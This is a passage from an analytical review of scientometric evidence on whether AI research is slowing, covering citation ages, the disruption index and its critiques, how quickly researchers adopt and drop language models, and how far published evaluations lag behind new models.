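Growth also varied from year to year. The number of language-processing papers on arXiv more than doubled in 2016 but rose by only 8% in 2022. If the literature as a whole slowed in the same way, the model predicts that citation age would level off and then rise, even if researchers were making discoveries as quickly as before. Citation age was nearly flat from 2020 to 2022, which fits that pattern, but three years are too few to confirm it.

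The clearest evidence of obsolescence comes from the two slower-growing categories, networking and data structures. Both grew by about 6% a year, so growth can't explain why references in networking were less than half as old as those in data structures. The model matches the age of references in data structures with almost no obsolescence, but it matches networking only if papers lose half their appeal about every 8 years. Algorithms presumably stay useful for longer than studies of particular network technologies.

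### The dispute over falling ages

Nguyen and Eger interpret the falling citation ages in AI as a natural result of a fast-moving field. Their main evidence is that the AI categories have both the fastest growth in submissions and the steepest falls in citation age.

But this correlation does not show that knowledge was advancing faster, because submissions only measure the number of papers. The automatic scoring of generated text comes closer to showing it. Measures from the early 2000s dominated that area for many years, until much better ones quickly replaced them in the late 2010s. The older measures became obsolete because of real improvement, though only in one small area.

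Wahle and colleagues dispute that growth is the explanation. Many fields are growing, they point out, and their citation ages have moved differently. To remove the effect of growth, they define a volume-adjusted citation age:

volume-adjusted citation age = mean citation age / log(V + 1)

Here V is the number of papers the field published that year. For language processing, they report that the adjusted figure fell 10.4% and the unadjusted figure fell 12.8%. They conclude that growth does not directly drive the shift to citing recent work.

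The formula can't support that conclusion. A short calculation, which appears in neither team's paper, shows why. Take a field that grows by 30% a year and whose authors always cite existing papers at random. Its mean citation age stays at 3.8 years. If it publishes 1,000 papers in the first year, it publishes about 13,800 ten years later:

| | Year 0 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 1,000 | 13,786 |
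| Mean citation age | 3.8 years | 3.8 years |
| log(V + 1), natural logarithm | 6.91 | 9.53 |
| Volume-adjusted citation age | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The adjusted figure falls by 28% because its divisor keeps rising, even though the authors' habits and the age of their references haven't changed. A drop in the adjusted figure is therefore not evidence of any change beyond growth.

For the same reason, the adjustment should make any fall in a growing field larger, but the reported fall got smaller. Either the two percentages measure different quantities, or language processing had fewer papers at the end of the series than at the peak, perhaps because OpenAlex had not yet indexed the latest ones.

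Wahle and colleagues also correlated a field's yearly number of papers with its mean citation age. A negative correlation means one tends to fall as the other rises.

| Field | 1980 to 2023 | 2000 to 2010 | 2010 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 0.19 | 0.65 | −0.47 |
| Machine learning | 0.29 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

In the model, citation age depends on the growth rate, not on the number of papers. Under steady growth, the number of papers rises while the age stays constant, so the two would not be correlated even though growth completely determines the age. The low overall correlation for language processing therefore doesn't rule out an effect of growth on citation age. The change of sign is also unsurprising, because citation ages in language processing rose until about 2014 and then fell. A steadily growing number of papers would correlate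 positively with them in one decade and negatively in the next.

A better test would compare the mean age of cited papers with the mean age of all papers available to cite, as Larivière and colleagues did for the twentieth century. If both fell together, growth in the literature would be enough to explain the change. If the mean age of cited papers fell faster, obsolescence or something else must have increased.

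Until someone makes that comparison for AI, both explanations remain possible. The mean age of references in language processing fell from 10.9 years in 2013 to 6.15 in 2022, which means g + d rose from about 0.09 to 0.16. Faster growth in the citable literature, from 10% to 18% a year, could have caused this, as could an equivalent rise in obsolescence. Wahle and colleagues are right that a correlation with growth doesn't show which explanation is correct, and the comparison between networking and data structures supports their view that growth can't explain everything.

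### Search engines and preprints

Online search could raise or lower the age of references, because it makes old papers easier to find but also helps researchers keep up with new ones. Pan and colleagues describe conflicting findings. One earlier study found that journals with more back issues online had references more concentrated on recent work, while two others found that older publications were gaining a larger share of citations.

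*Back to the past* (2016), which examines the role of academic search engines, argues that growth in the literature alone cannot explain the rise in citations to old documents. But search engines can't have started that rise, because Larivière and colleagues found that the share of citations going to work 11 to 20 years old began to increase around 1960, long before online search. They think computerized search tools contributed later.

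The effect of preprints is clearer. In astronomy, the age of references had been rising for two decades and began to fall in 1991, the year arXiv opened. In nuclear and particle physics, it began to fall in the mid-1990s. Larivière and colleagues attribute both changes to faster access to new research.

Switching to preprints should lower the age of references only once, because after the switch a field has little publication delay left to remove. In the branch of particle physics that Nguyen and Eger studied, citation ages were rising again between 2013 and 2022.

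Preprints probably explain some of the fall in the age of AI references, but not most of it. A delay between writing and publication makes every reference older by the length of the delay, so removing a journal delay of 6 to 18 months would lower the mean age by about that much. In language processing, the mean age fell by 4.75 years. The citing papers in that comparison were on arXiv at both dates, so preprints could have lowered the mean only by making the cited works available sooner.

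### Reviewers and newcomers

Wahle and colleagues suggest that reviewers, conferences and institutions may favour recent references, and that pressure to publish leads researchers to split their work into many small papers. They don't measure either effect. Interviews with scholars from Herman's 2004 studies, which Traag summarizes, offer some support. Most of the scholars searched only the last few years of literature, because going further back would not show that they were up to date. They found older work mainly by following the references in newer papers.

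A 2008 study by Gingras and colleagues, also in Traag's review, found that young researchers cite newer work and that their references get older as they do. An influx of students into AI would therefore lower the mean citation age even if established researchers didn't change their citation habits.

### AI writing and search tools

Researchers now use language models to help write papers and find sources. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared researchers before and after their abstracts first showed signs of AI assistance, using similar researchers without such signs as a control group. The references cited by researchers who adopted the tools became about 0.38 years (four to five months) younger.

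They also looked at which arXiv papers people opened after Microsoft added an AI chatbot to Bing in February 2023. The median age of papers opened by visitors from Bing fell by about two months relative to visitors from Google. This is better evidence that the tool made a difference, because Microsoft rather than the researchers chose the date, but it only covers which papers people opened, not which ones they cited.

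The comparison of authors is weaker evidence of cause. The software that detects AI assistance makes mistakes, authors chose when to adopt the tools, and the sample left out core AI subfields.

The November 2026 study by Chen and colleagues compared the age of references cited by authors with more and with fewer signs of AI assistance. The gap was 1.59 years in 2025 and 2026, but it had already been 0.75 years before 2023, when hardly anyone could have used AI tools to write. Nearly half the gap therefore reflects existing differences between authors who adopted the tools and those who didn't, rather than an effect of the tools.

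The remaining 0.84 years of the gap appeared later. AI tools may have caused this, but authors with more signs of AI assistance may also have moved into faster-growing topics. The study covers only people who published as first author every year from 2023 to 2026, and its scores measure how closely an abstract resembles AI writing, not how the author found sources.

An experiment with language models found a shift in the opposite direction. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) removed the references from 166 machine-learning papers published at leading conferences and asked models to suggest replacements from memory. About 64% of GPT-4's suggestions were real papers. These were somewhat older than the original references, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher.

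The results can both be right because they measure different things. Algaba et al. tested what models recall without a search tool. Models more readily recall papers that many others have discussed, and it takes time for a paper to be widely discussed. Kusumegi et al. and Chen et al. measured what authors published, after any searching and checking. Current tools usually search the literature, so the experiment on memory is a poor guide to how they affect references today.

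These tools cannot have caused the fall in the age of citations in AI papers between 2014 and 2021, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. They matter more for the missing data from 2023 onwards, when they alone could shift the mean age by a few months in either direction.

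## How quickly researchers take up and drop language models

The language models researchers use as tools are a better indicator of capability than the papers they cite. Someone who needs to classify thousands of documents has a practical reason to switch when a better model arrives, and less reason if new models are hardly better than old ones. Trišović (2026) found that the use of newer large language models (LLMs) peaks and fades sooner than the use of older ones did (*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*). This trend is probably real, but its rate is doubtful.

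### Separating use from background mention

Trišović selected 62 models released between 2019 and 2023 and used Semantic Scholar to find 108,514 papers that cite them. All the models were publicly available, and each had at least three years of recorded use.

Many papers cite a model only as background. To find the papers that used one, Trišović gave the citing sentences, with some surrounding text, to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. It sorted them into background mentions, uses of the unmodified model, and uses that involved training the model further. A paper counted as using a model if at least one sentence fell into either of the last two groups. Using a model to polish the paper's text did not count. That left 22,504 papers, about one in five.

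In a hand-labelled sample, the classifier mistook 6.0% of background sentences for use and found only 57.6% of the sentences that did describe use. The first error matters more because there were nearly four background papers for every paper that used a model, so even a low error rate could add many false users. Trišović corrected the counts for this. The study compares each model with its own peak rather than with other models, so missed uses would distort the results only if the share missed changed as a model aged.

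The study uses two measures:

- **Time-to-peak** is a model's age when the most papers per year use it.
- **Lifespan** is the length of the period around the peak when use stays at or above half the peak level. If use peaks at 100 papers a year, the lifespan is the period with at least 50 papers a year.

Yearly counts are noisy, so Trišović fitted a parabola to each model's counts and used the curve to measure time-to-peak and lifespan. For 57 models, the curve rose, peaked and fell. Each later release year was associated with a 27% shorter time-to-peak and a 23% shorter lifespan.

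Trišović also fitted one curve to all the models from each release year. The table shows each curve's peak age and the approximate date of the peak, which is the release year plus the peak age.

| Release year | Peak age (years) | Approximate date of peak | Years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 | start of 2023 | 7 |
| 2020 | 3.4 | spring 2023 | 6 |
| 2021 | 2.9 | end of 2023 | 5 |
| 2022 | 2.0 | start of 2024 | 4 |
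| 2023 | 1.5 | mid-2024 | 3 |

### Does the short record explain the result?

The data end in 2025, so a model from 2023 could not have shown a peak at four years. Trišović left out models whose use was still rising, but there were only three, so this can't have changed the averages much. Fitting a parabola to three yearly counts is a larger problem. Suppose 10 papers used a model in 2023, 80 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Use is still rising, but the parabola through those points peaks at an age of 2.4 years, just before the end of the data, so under the study's rules the model has already peaked.

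But use of most of the 2023 models probably did decline. The published curve for those models implies that their average use fell between 2024 and 2025 by about 40% of the peak level. Some of that fall could be due to missing data, since Trišović used a February 2026 copy of Semantic Scholar, which may not have included every paper from late 2025.

Trišović ran several checks, and the most relevant one removes the models with the shortest records:

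| Models included | Change in time-to-peak per release year |
|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | −27.2% |
| 2019 to 2022 | −23.5% |
| 2019 to 2021 | −17.9% |

Trišović argues that the effect would have fallen towards zero if short records had caused it. The effect remained, but it shrank by a third. The check also removes only part of the problem, because the 2019 models still have two more years of data than the 2021 models.

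A fairer comparison would follow every model for the same number of years, which the published curves roughly allow. The 2019 models were still gaining users at the end of their first four calendar years, while the 2022 models peaked halfway through theirs and then declined. Missing years cannot explain that difference, so the 2022 models did peak earlier.

The lifespan result is weaker. After adjusting for model size, Trišović estimates that models from 2023 had lifespans about 3.8 years shorter than those from 2019, but the 2023 models also have 4 fewer years of data. For the release years in between, the estimated lifespans also shrink by roughly as much as the records do, as one would expect if the estimates depended mainly on how many years of data there were.

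Trišović also replaced the half-peak threshold with values from 30% to 70%, and lifespans shortened at nearly the same yearly rate each time. This check was very unlikely to give a different result. A parabola with height h and steepness c has width 2√(h(1 − θ)/c) at a fraction θ of its peak, so changing θ multiplies every model's lifespan by the same factor and leaves the percentage differences between models unchanged.

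More flexible curves gave similar peak ages, and the result held when Trišović counted each family of related models only once, but neither check extends the period the data cover.

### A boom that lifted old models too

The peak dates in the table suggest another explanation. The models were released over four years, but they all peaked within about eighteen months, between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024. Far more researchers began working with language models after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A model from 2019 may have peaked in 2023 because the number of potential users was growing so fast, even if it was already losing share to newer models.

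Suppose 20 papers used language models in 2020, 10 of them a certain model, and 1,000 papers used language models in 2023, 40 of them that same model. The number of papers using the model peaked in 2023, but its share had fallen from 50% to 4%. Measured by share, models from 2019 might also have had short careers, in which case careers would have shortened by less than 27% a year since then. Trišović acknowledges that the growth of a field affects these curves but does not report shares.

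Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, collected 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education and other areas, and assigned each paper to the most capable model it tested. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was that model in 581 papers in 2023, 1,354 in 2024 and 1,148 in 2025. This supports Trišović's finding of an early peak, with different papers and a different method. The decline after the peak is larger when measured as a share of all the papers than as a count. The number of GPT-4 papers fell by 15%, while their share fell from at least 23% in 2024 to 13% in 2025. Assigning each paper only to its most capable model exaggerates both declines, because papers that tested GPT-4 alongside a stronger model don't count towards GPT-4's total.

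GPT-4 was the most common main model that researchers tested in every quarter from early 2024 to the autumn of 2025, two and a half years after its release, even though its use had already peaked.

### Better successors, more releases or withdrawn products

Researchers might drop a model because a better one has replaced it. Trišović's data fit that explanation, but the study notes that they do not identify the cause. Use could also fade faster because there are more models to choose from, or because companies withdraw their products.

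Trišović's result can't be due to developers withdrawing their models. Of the 55 models in the study's breakdown by type, 53 are open, so anyone can download and keep running them.

Model retirement matters especially for the commercial products that many researchers use. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. About 78% of the mentions were of closed commercial models. In 42% of cases, the developer had retired the model before the paper came out or was due to retire it within the next two years. In 2.9%, the model was already gone at publication.

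Anthropic, for example, released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025. A third of the 172 papers that used it appeared after its retirement. A company can therefore make a model unavailable after sixteen months, whether or not researchers still find it useful. But use of GPT-4 declined in 2025, before the retirement OpenAI had scheduled for October 2026. Wolfrath and colleagues worked only from abstracts and vendors' schedules and did not ask why researchers chose or dropped a model.

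The number of available models has grown. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) reports that the number of model families named in medical papers rose from 5 in the first quarter of 2023 to 37 in the second quarter of 2026, while the most popular family's share of mentions fell from 72% to 25%. With so many alternatives, an individual model could lose users quickly even if newer models were no better.

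Some old models have also kept most of their users. In 2025, RoBERTa and GPT-2, both from 2019, still had nearly 80% of their peak use in Trišović's data. GPT-2 was far weaker than the leading models of 2025, so its continued use does not mean that AI had stopped improving. Researchers may need a small model that runs cheaply on their own computers, or a familiar one for comparison. Rapid turnover does not show improvement either, because researchers have to test newer models to know whether they are better.

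### Published tests lag behind the newest models

If researchers are switching models faster, the models in new papers should be fairly recent. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, checked this in 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model named in each study was typically 281 days old at publication. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the tested models already had a public successor in the same family. Only three studies clearly repeated any of their tests with a successor.

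The audit measures the delay between a model's release and the published evidence about it. It uses only the newest model in each study, so it understates the age of the other models. Iacono chose the studies by hand to cover a variety of topics and was the only person to code them, so the figures do not describe the field as a whole. They also cover a single year, so they can't show whether the delay is growing.

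Bin Tareaf and colleagues had a much larger sample in medicine, where they could calculate a delay for 5,775 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Over that period, the average age of the newest model each paper named rose from about 4 months to about 18.

The two studies measure different things, so this result need not contradict Trišović's finding. A model family with no new releases gets three months older every quarter. If medical researchers had kept using the same mix of families as in 2023, the average age would have reached about 33 months by mid-2026. They moved to newer models fast enough to offset only 56% of that ageing. The average age also started unusually low because ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023.

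The delay in medicine comes mostly from the choice of model rather than from slow research. Randomised trials tested older models than other studies did, and 62% of the trials tested a family that Bin Tareaf and colleagues classed as discontinued. Trials that used a family still receiving updates were no further behind than other studies, although there were only 22 such trials.

Gringras and Salahshoor measured the delay in capability points rather than months, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The best model tested in the typical paper scored 10.45 points below the best model available at the time, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. They estimated the average step between successive generations of the same kind of model at about 12 points. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because most papers did not give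 a test date and Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume one, 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the typical gap was 3.52 points.

A widening gap means that the best available models improved faster than the models in published tests. This is evidence against a stall, but it comes from benchmark scores, not the publication record. In 2025, the best model in 810 of 8,775 papers was GPT-3.5 or older, although most of those papers listed the model only as "ChatGPT", so Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume the version. A reader who relied on such papers could easily conclude that AI had barely advanced since 2022.

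### How quickly papers reach 100 citations

New papers also attract citations faster than they used to. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. For the most-cited 20% in each subfield, they counted the days each paper took to reach 100 citations. Between 2010 and 2019, the average fell from about 1,100 days to 400 in computer vision, and from 1,100 to 800 across the five subfields.

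The change extended beyond the most famous papers. Among all papers with at least 25 citations, the average time to reach 25 fell from about 1,150 days to 700 over the whole period. In research on the web and information retrieval, it fell less, from 1,000 days to 800.

Unlike the age of references, these figures follow individual papers forward from publication. They fit the idea that AI researchers adopt new results quickly. But a fixed threshold of 100 citations gets easier to reach as the literature grows and reference lists lengthen, even if the papers are no more useful. Li and colleagues did not adjust for this.

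They speculate that preprints and shared code sped up citation, and that vision moved fastest because its standard test datasets make results quick to reproduce. Preprints could also shorten the measured time without ideas spreading any faster, if other researchers cite a paper before its official publication date.

The figures for the newest papers are the least reliable. A 2022 paper that will take five years to reach 100 citations had not reached them when the study was done, so the average includes only the faster papers. The fall during the 2010s is less affected, because those papers have had more time to collect citations.

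## Team size, disruptiveness and breadth in the publication record

The better evidence for stagnation is how much effort new results take and how rarely new work replaces old work. The age of references is poor evidence for it.

### The burden of knowledge

As a field matures, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. Economists call this the burden of knowledge. Researchers can cope with it by training for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in bigger teams, so a growing burden should lead to larger teams and longer reference lists.

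AI research teams have grown. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, found that the average number of authors on AI conference papers rose steadily from 2005 to 2020, in both universities and companies. A blogger testing the burden of knowledge in AI found that teams and reference lists had grown. The sample contained 5,186 technical papers from 12 long-established journals and conferences, going back to the early 1980s, and 1,422 prominent arXiv papers from 2012 onwards. Both trends were steeper in the arXiv papers.

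One reader objected that publishing norms could explain the growth in team size, because graduate students are under more pressure to publish than they used to be and can easily collect papers by joining each other's projects. The blogger accepted that this was possible and called the evidence weak, but pointed out that teams on patents have grown too, which academic norms can't explain.

*Where is the acceleration of science?* reports that research output per author on arXiv has risen since November 2022, mostly through larger teams. Larger teams can raise output per author without producing more papers. For example, if two researchers who each write one paper a year alone start adding each other as coauthors, their team size and individual yearly counts double, but they still write two papers a year between them.

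The reference lists fit the burden-of-knowledge explanation even less well. In language processing, all of the growth in these lists between 2014 and 2021 came from works less than ten years old. If researchers were struggling with a growing stock of knowledge, we would expect them to cite more old work, although they may learn much of it from textbooks they never cite.

### Papers, patents and computing power

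Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compared the output of AI research with its resources over about five decades. The number of AI papers and patents per year doubled about every ten years, while computing resources doubled about every two. AI research therefore appears to need enormous increases in computing power to produce modest increases in output.

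Douglas and Verstyuk explain the difference with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is research output, K is computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is their productivity. The exponent α sets how strongly output responds to computing power. Douglas and Verstyuk based it on the share of income that American research and development firms spend on staff, about 80%, rather than fitting it to the AI data. If markets are competitive, the exponent for researchers is then 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for α.

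Computing power that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in ten years, and 32^0.2 = 2, so five doublings of computing power double research output once a decade. Growth in the number of researchers should raise output faster still. In the past decade, papers and patents have mostly fallen short of what the model predicts.

The exponents imply steeply diminishing returns to computing power. Ten times as much computing power multiplies output by only 1.58, whereas ten times as many researchers multiply it by 6.3. Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that cheaper computing has been the main driver of AI progress, because computing power grew so much, but that people underrate the contribution of researchers.

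Doubling every ten years is still exponential growth, at about 7% a year, so none of this amounts to stagnation. Papers and patents are the slowest of Douglas and Verstyuk's output measures. An index they built from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, and patents grew about as fast from 2012. The index needs careful reading because it rises when researchers introduce a new benchmark as well as when scores improve. The result for chess programs also depends on the unit. Douglas and Verstyuk treat a chess rating as a logarithm, so a steady gain in rating points counts as exponential growth.

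Their measure of computing power covers the whole American economy, and they assume that a constant fraction of it goes to AI, although they doubt this assumption. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had revenue equal to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. The computing power behind recent AI research has therefore probably grown faster than their series shows, which would help explain why the benchmark measures grew so quickly.

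They also note that the "AI winters", the periods of lost funding and intellectual setbacks between the 1970s and the 1990s, don't stand out as exceptions to their model. But before 2000, their series have only one data point per decade, which could easily hide a slump of several years.

### The disruption index

The best-known evidence of a slowdown in science comes from a measure of whether a paper replaces the work it builds on. To calculate the disruption index of a paper, one takes the later papers, usually from the next five years, that cite either the paper itself or any of its references. These fall into three groups:

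- F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

disruption index = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Suppose that of ten later papers, five cite only the paper, two cite both it and its references, and three cite only the references. The index is then (5 − 2) / 10 = 0.3. It would be 1 if all ten cited only the paper, and −1 if all ten cited both.

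The reasoning is that later authors who cite a paper without citing its sources no longer need those sources. A low score means the paper adds to earlier work without replacing it, which can be just as useful. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* that the index measures relative innovation, or how far a paper displaces the most-cited work on its reference list.

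In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analyzed 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. The average disruptiveness index fell for both. The number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same while the total grew quickly, so their share shrank.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, collected 105 studies with evidence on the trend in disruptiveness, and the large majority report a decline. Some of these studies don't use citations. One measured the wording of American patents, and another compared successive models of cars. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the paper's five authors, so it is not an independent check on their work, but most of the studies it collects are by other people.

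### How much of the decline is real

Critics have found two ways in which the average index could fall without any change in how innovative papers are. Both are easy to see with the ten papers from the example:

| | F | B | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.30 |
| The paper also cites a popular work, which ten more later papers cite | 5 | 2 | 13 | 0.15 |
| The database has lost the paper's reference list | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

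*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) deals with the last row. A paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1 if anyone cites it. Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers with that score in the database behind the *Nature* study. A bug in charting software had left them out of the published histograms, but the averages included them.

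In a second, open database, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues checked 100 of these papers and found that 93 did have references. Records without references were more common among older papers, so the average score fell as record-keeping improved. Excluding these records nearly eliminated the decline for papers and reduced it for patents. Excluding them had the same effect in a set of 1.68 million computer science papers from 1970 to 2010.

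Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that much of the problem lay in the critics' own database. It included millions of editorials, obituaries and other items that normally have no references, among them 456 *For Dummies* guides and several *Captain Underpants* books. The database used for the *Nature* study contained 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had looked up, and it had the references for 45 of those 48.

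Park and colleagues also pointed out that the critics' own statistical model still shows a decline. Allowing for missing references in that model cuts the fall in the index for papers since the mid-1940s from about 0.16 to 0.04. The model gives a fall of 0.082 for the *Nature* data. For comparison, the average paper scores 0.040 and the average Nobel-winning paper 0.131. Missing references therefore explain much of the decline in the critics' database, but not all of the decline in either database.

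The other criticism is that longer reference lists bias the index. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, found that the average list grew from 9 references in the 1960s to 23 in the 2000s. A longer list is more likely to include a work that thousands of later papers cite. R then becomes very large and moves the index towards zero, as in the middle row of the table. In their data, papers with 50 references scored about 0.06 lower than otherwise similar papers with 5.

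The length of reference lists also affects the link between disruption and team size. Earlier research had found that larger teams produce less disruptive papers, which would make the growth of AI teams look worrying. But larger teams write longer reference lists. After Petersen and colleagues allowed for this, papers by ten authors scored slightly higher on disruption than single-author papers.

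One answer to Petersen and colleagues is to leave R out of the formula. Park and colleagues did so and still found a decline, while the index stayed flat in networks where they shuffled the citations at random. This addresses the growth of R, but not the critics' further point that authors now cite themselves more often, which tends to increase B.

The choice of formula can reverse the result. Bentley, Borycz and colleagues (2023), in *Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?*, reanalysed the *Nature* data with an index weighted to account for growth in publishing and differences in papers' impact. The weighted index stayed near neutral for fifty years and has risen modestly since 2000.

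Disruptiveness has probably declined, since many different methods have found a decline, but the size of the decline is very uncertain. The *Nature* data end in 2010, before deep learning became the dominant approach in AI, so they can't show whether AI research has slowed since.

### The index in AI papers

Several teams have applied the index to AI, where disruptiveness seems to have risen among recent papers. Liang and colleagues found a dramatic increase after 2010 in papers at AI conferences. Tang and colleagues, in a 2024 study listed in the inventory by Wu and colleagues, found that the average disruptiveness of 646,100 AI papers fell from 1950 to 2014 and then began to climb. Park and colleagues themselves cite AI as a young or fast-changing field where disruptiveness is increasing, and take such exceptions as a sign that the decline elsewhere does not result from a flaw in the measure.

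The evidence is not unanimous. A thesis found that AI papers were still becoming less disruptive up to 2020. Another study, which measured disruption from the text of about 665,000 papers by AI researchers up to 2023, also reports a decline. AI patents became less disruptive too over the two decades to 2020, in nearly every subcategory.

The rise after 2014 may also reflect a change in citation habits, because references in language processing began to get younger that year. An author who cites mostly recent work is more likely to cite a paper without citing its older sources, which moves the citing paper from group B to group F and raises the index. The disruption index and the age of references may therefore reflect the same change. Longer reference lists should have lowered the index, and nobody appears to have separated these effects for AI.

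A paper can score high on disruption without being especially original. In the study by Liang and colleagues, papers from companies scored 42% higher on disruption than papers from universities, but the university papers combined their sources in more unusual ways, which is a common measure of novelty. Liang and colleagues suggest that companies score well because they tend to propose new network designs that make earlier ones outdated. If so, the disruption index partly reflects improvements in performance, and its rise in AI is evidence against a stall.

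### Are AI researchers working on fewer ideas?

The case that ideas are stagnating is stronger for their variety. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an October 2026 preprint by Lu, Bao and colleagues on computer science research from 1990 to 2025. The preprint's results suggest that a major AI breakthrough can draw so many researchers to the winning approach that fewer kinds of ideas are available for the next discovery. As the newsletter stresses, this is a hypothesis about how research works, and it does not show that models are improving more slowly.

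*Where is the acceleration of science?* reports a similar pattern on arXiv. Since November 2022, titles and abstracts in the AI category have become more alike, mentioning large language models much more often and other machine-learning methods less often. This fits some researchers' complaint that the field has narrowed to one architecture. The paper also finds no sign that arXiv papers contain more results than before, as measured by their figures, tables and theorems.

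Narrowing research to a method that works can speed up improvement for years because more people work on it. It hurts progress later if the method reaches its limit and few people have been developing alternatives.

### What happens to science that uses AI

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, is much cited for its finding about narrowing. The study is about scientists who use AI as a tool, so it can't show whether AI research is stagnating. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and leaves out computer science and mathematics because those fields develop AI methods themselves.

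Hao and colleagues trained a language model to use titles and abstracts to identify papers that used AI. It found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. AI may not have caused all of these differences, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt it. However, the advantage in papers and citations remained among scientists with similar early careers.

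Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with software that turns each paper into a point in space, placing papers on similar subjects close together. They then measured how widely the points were spread in samples of papers. Samples of AI-assisted papers were 4.63% less spread out than samples of other papers, and the narrowing appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to AI-assisted work moving towards the areas with the most data. They also found 22% less engagement among the scientists who followed up on AI-assisted papers.

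The 4.63% is the difference between papers that used AI and papers that didn't. It does not mean that science as a whole has lost nearly 5% of its topics. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so a loss that large would be hard to explain. Most of the period predates chatbots, and the most common tools included older statistical methods such as support vector machines. Hao and colleagues describe their results for the most recent generation of AI as preliminary.

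Teams that used AI were about 19% smaller, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists. If AI tools can replace some of the work of junior colleagues, team size could start to fall even while discoveries keep getting harder, which would make team size a worse measure of the burden of knowledge.

### Can output rise while progress slows?

In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor use much of this evidence to argue that there is what they call a production–progress paradox. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress was constant or slowing by the available measures.

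They don't rely on the disruption index alone, and acknowledge that AlphaFold, the protein-structure model whose developers won a Nobel Prize in 2024, does not score as disruptive on it. Their other evidence includes a survey in which scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries from the early and late twentieth century as roughly equally important, despite huge growth in funding and staff. Another analysis found that about 90% of the prizewinning work in 1970 had appeared in the preceding 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015. This could mean that great discoveries have become rarer, or just that committees take longer to recognise them.

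Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the overproduction of papers is part of the cause. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when thousands more appear, they rely on famous ones and overlook unfamiliar ideas. Universities also reward long publication lists, which encourages safe projects. If they are right, using AI to write papers faster would do little to speed up progress, because the number of papers is not what limits it.

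*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers, gives this some support. The more than 600 scientists surveyed about their use of AI reported saving almost seven hours a week and spending most of that time on more research. But they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a heavy demand for checking AI output, so the delay had moved to a later stage of the work.

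The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that progress per paper or per researcher is different from overall progress. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, describes the slowdown as less economic growth per researcher. That can happen while a technology advances exponentially, as with computer chips, an example Narayanan and Kapoor cite themselves. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. Economists have found that research productivity in semiconductors fell over that time because each improvement took more researchers than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this point, writing that the decline relative to inputs is much clearer than the aggregate trend.

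They also apply their argument to AI research, where some people now co-author close to 100 papers a year while, in their view, the perceived pace of progress "seems mostly flat". They do not measure that pace. Their description may be fair for new ideas, but it does not match the evidence on capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined.

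The reply holds only if inputs keep growing. If each advance in AI takes more computing power and more researchers than the last, progress will slow when either becomes hard to expand. Douglas and Verstyuk point out that AI's rising share of the world's computing power can make up for slower improvement in chips only for a while, because that share can't exceed 100%.

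## Forecasts that old ideas would run out, 2017 to 2025

Since at least 2017, people have predicted that AI progress would slow down because it depends on old ideas. Several predictions are now old enough to check. Most of the facts behind them were correct, but the slowdown did not happen.

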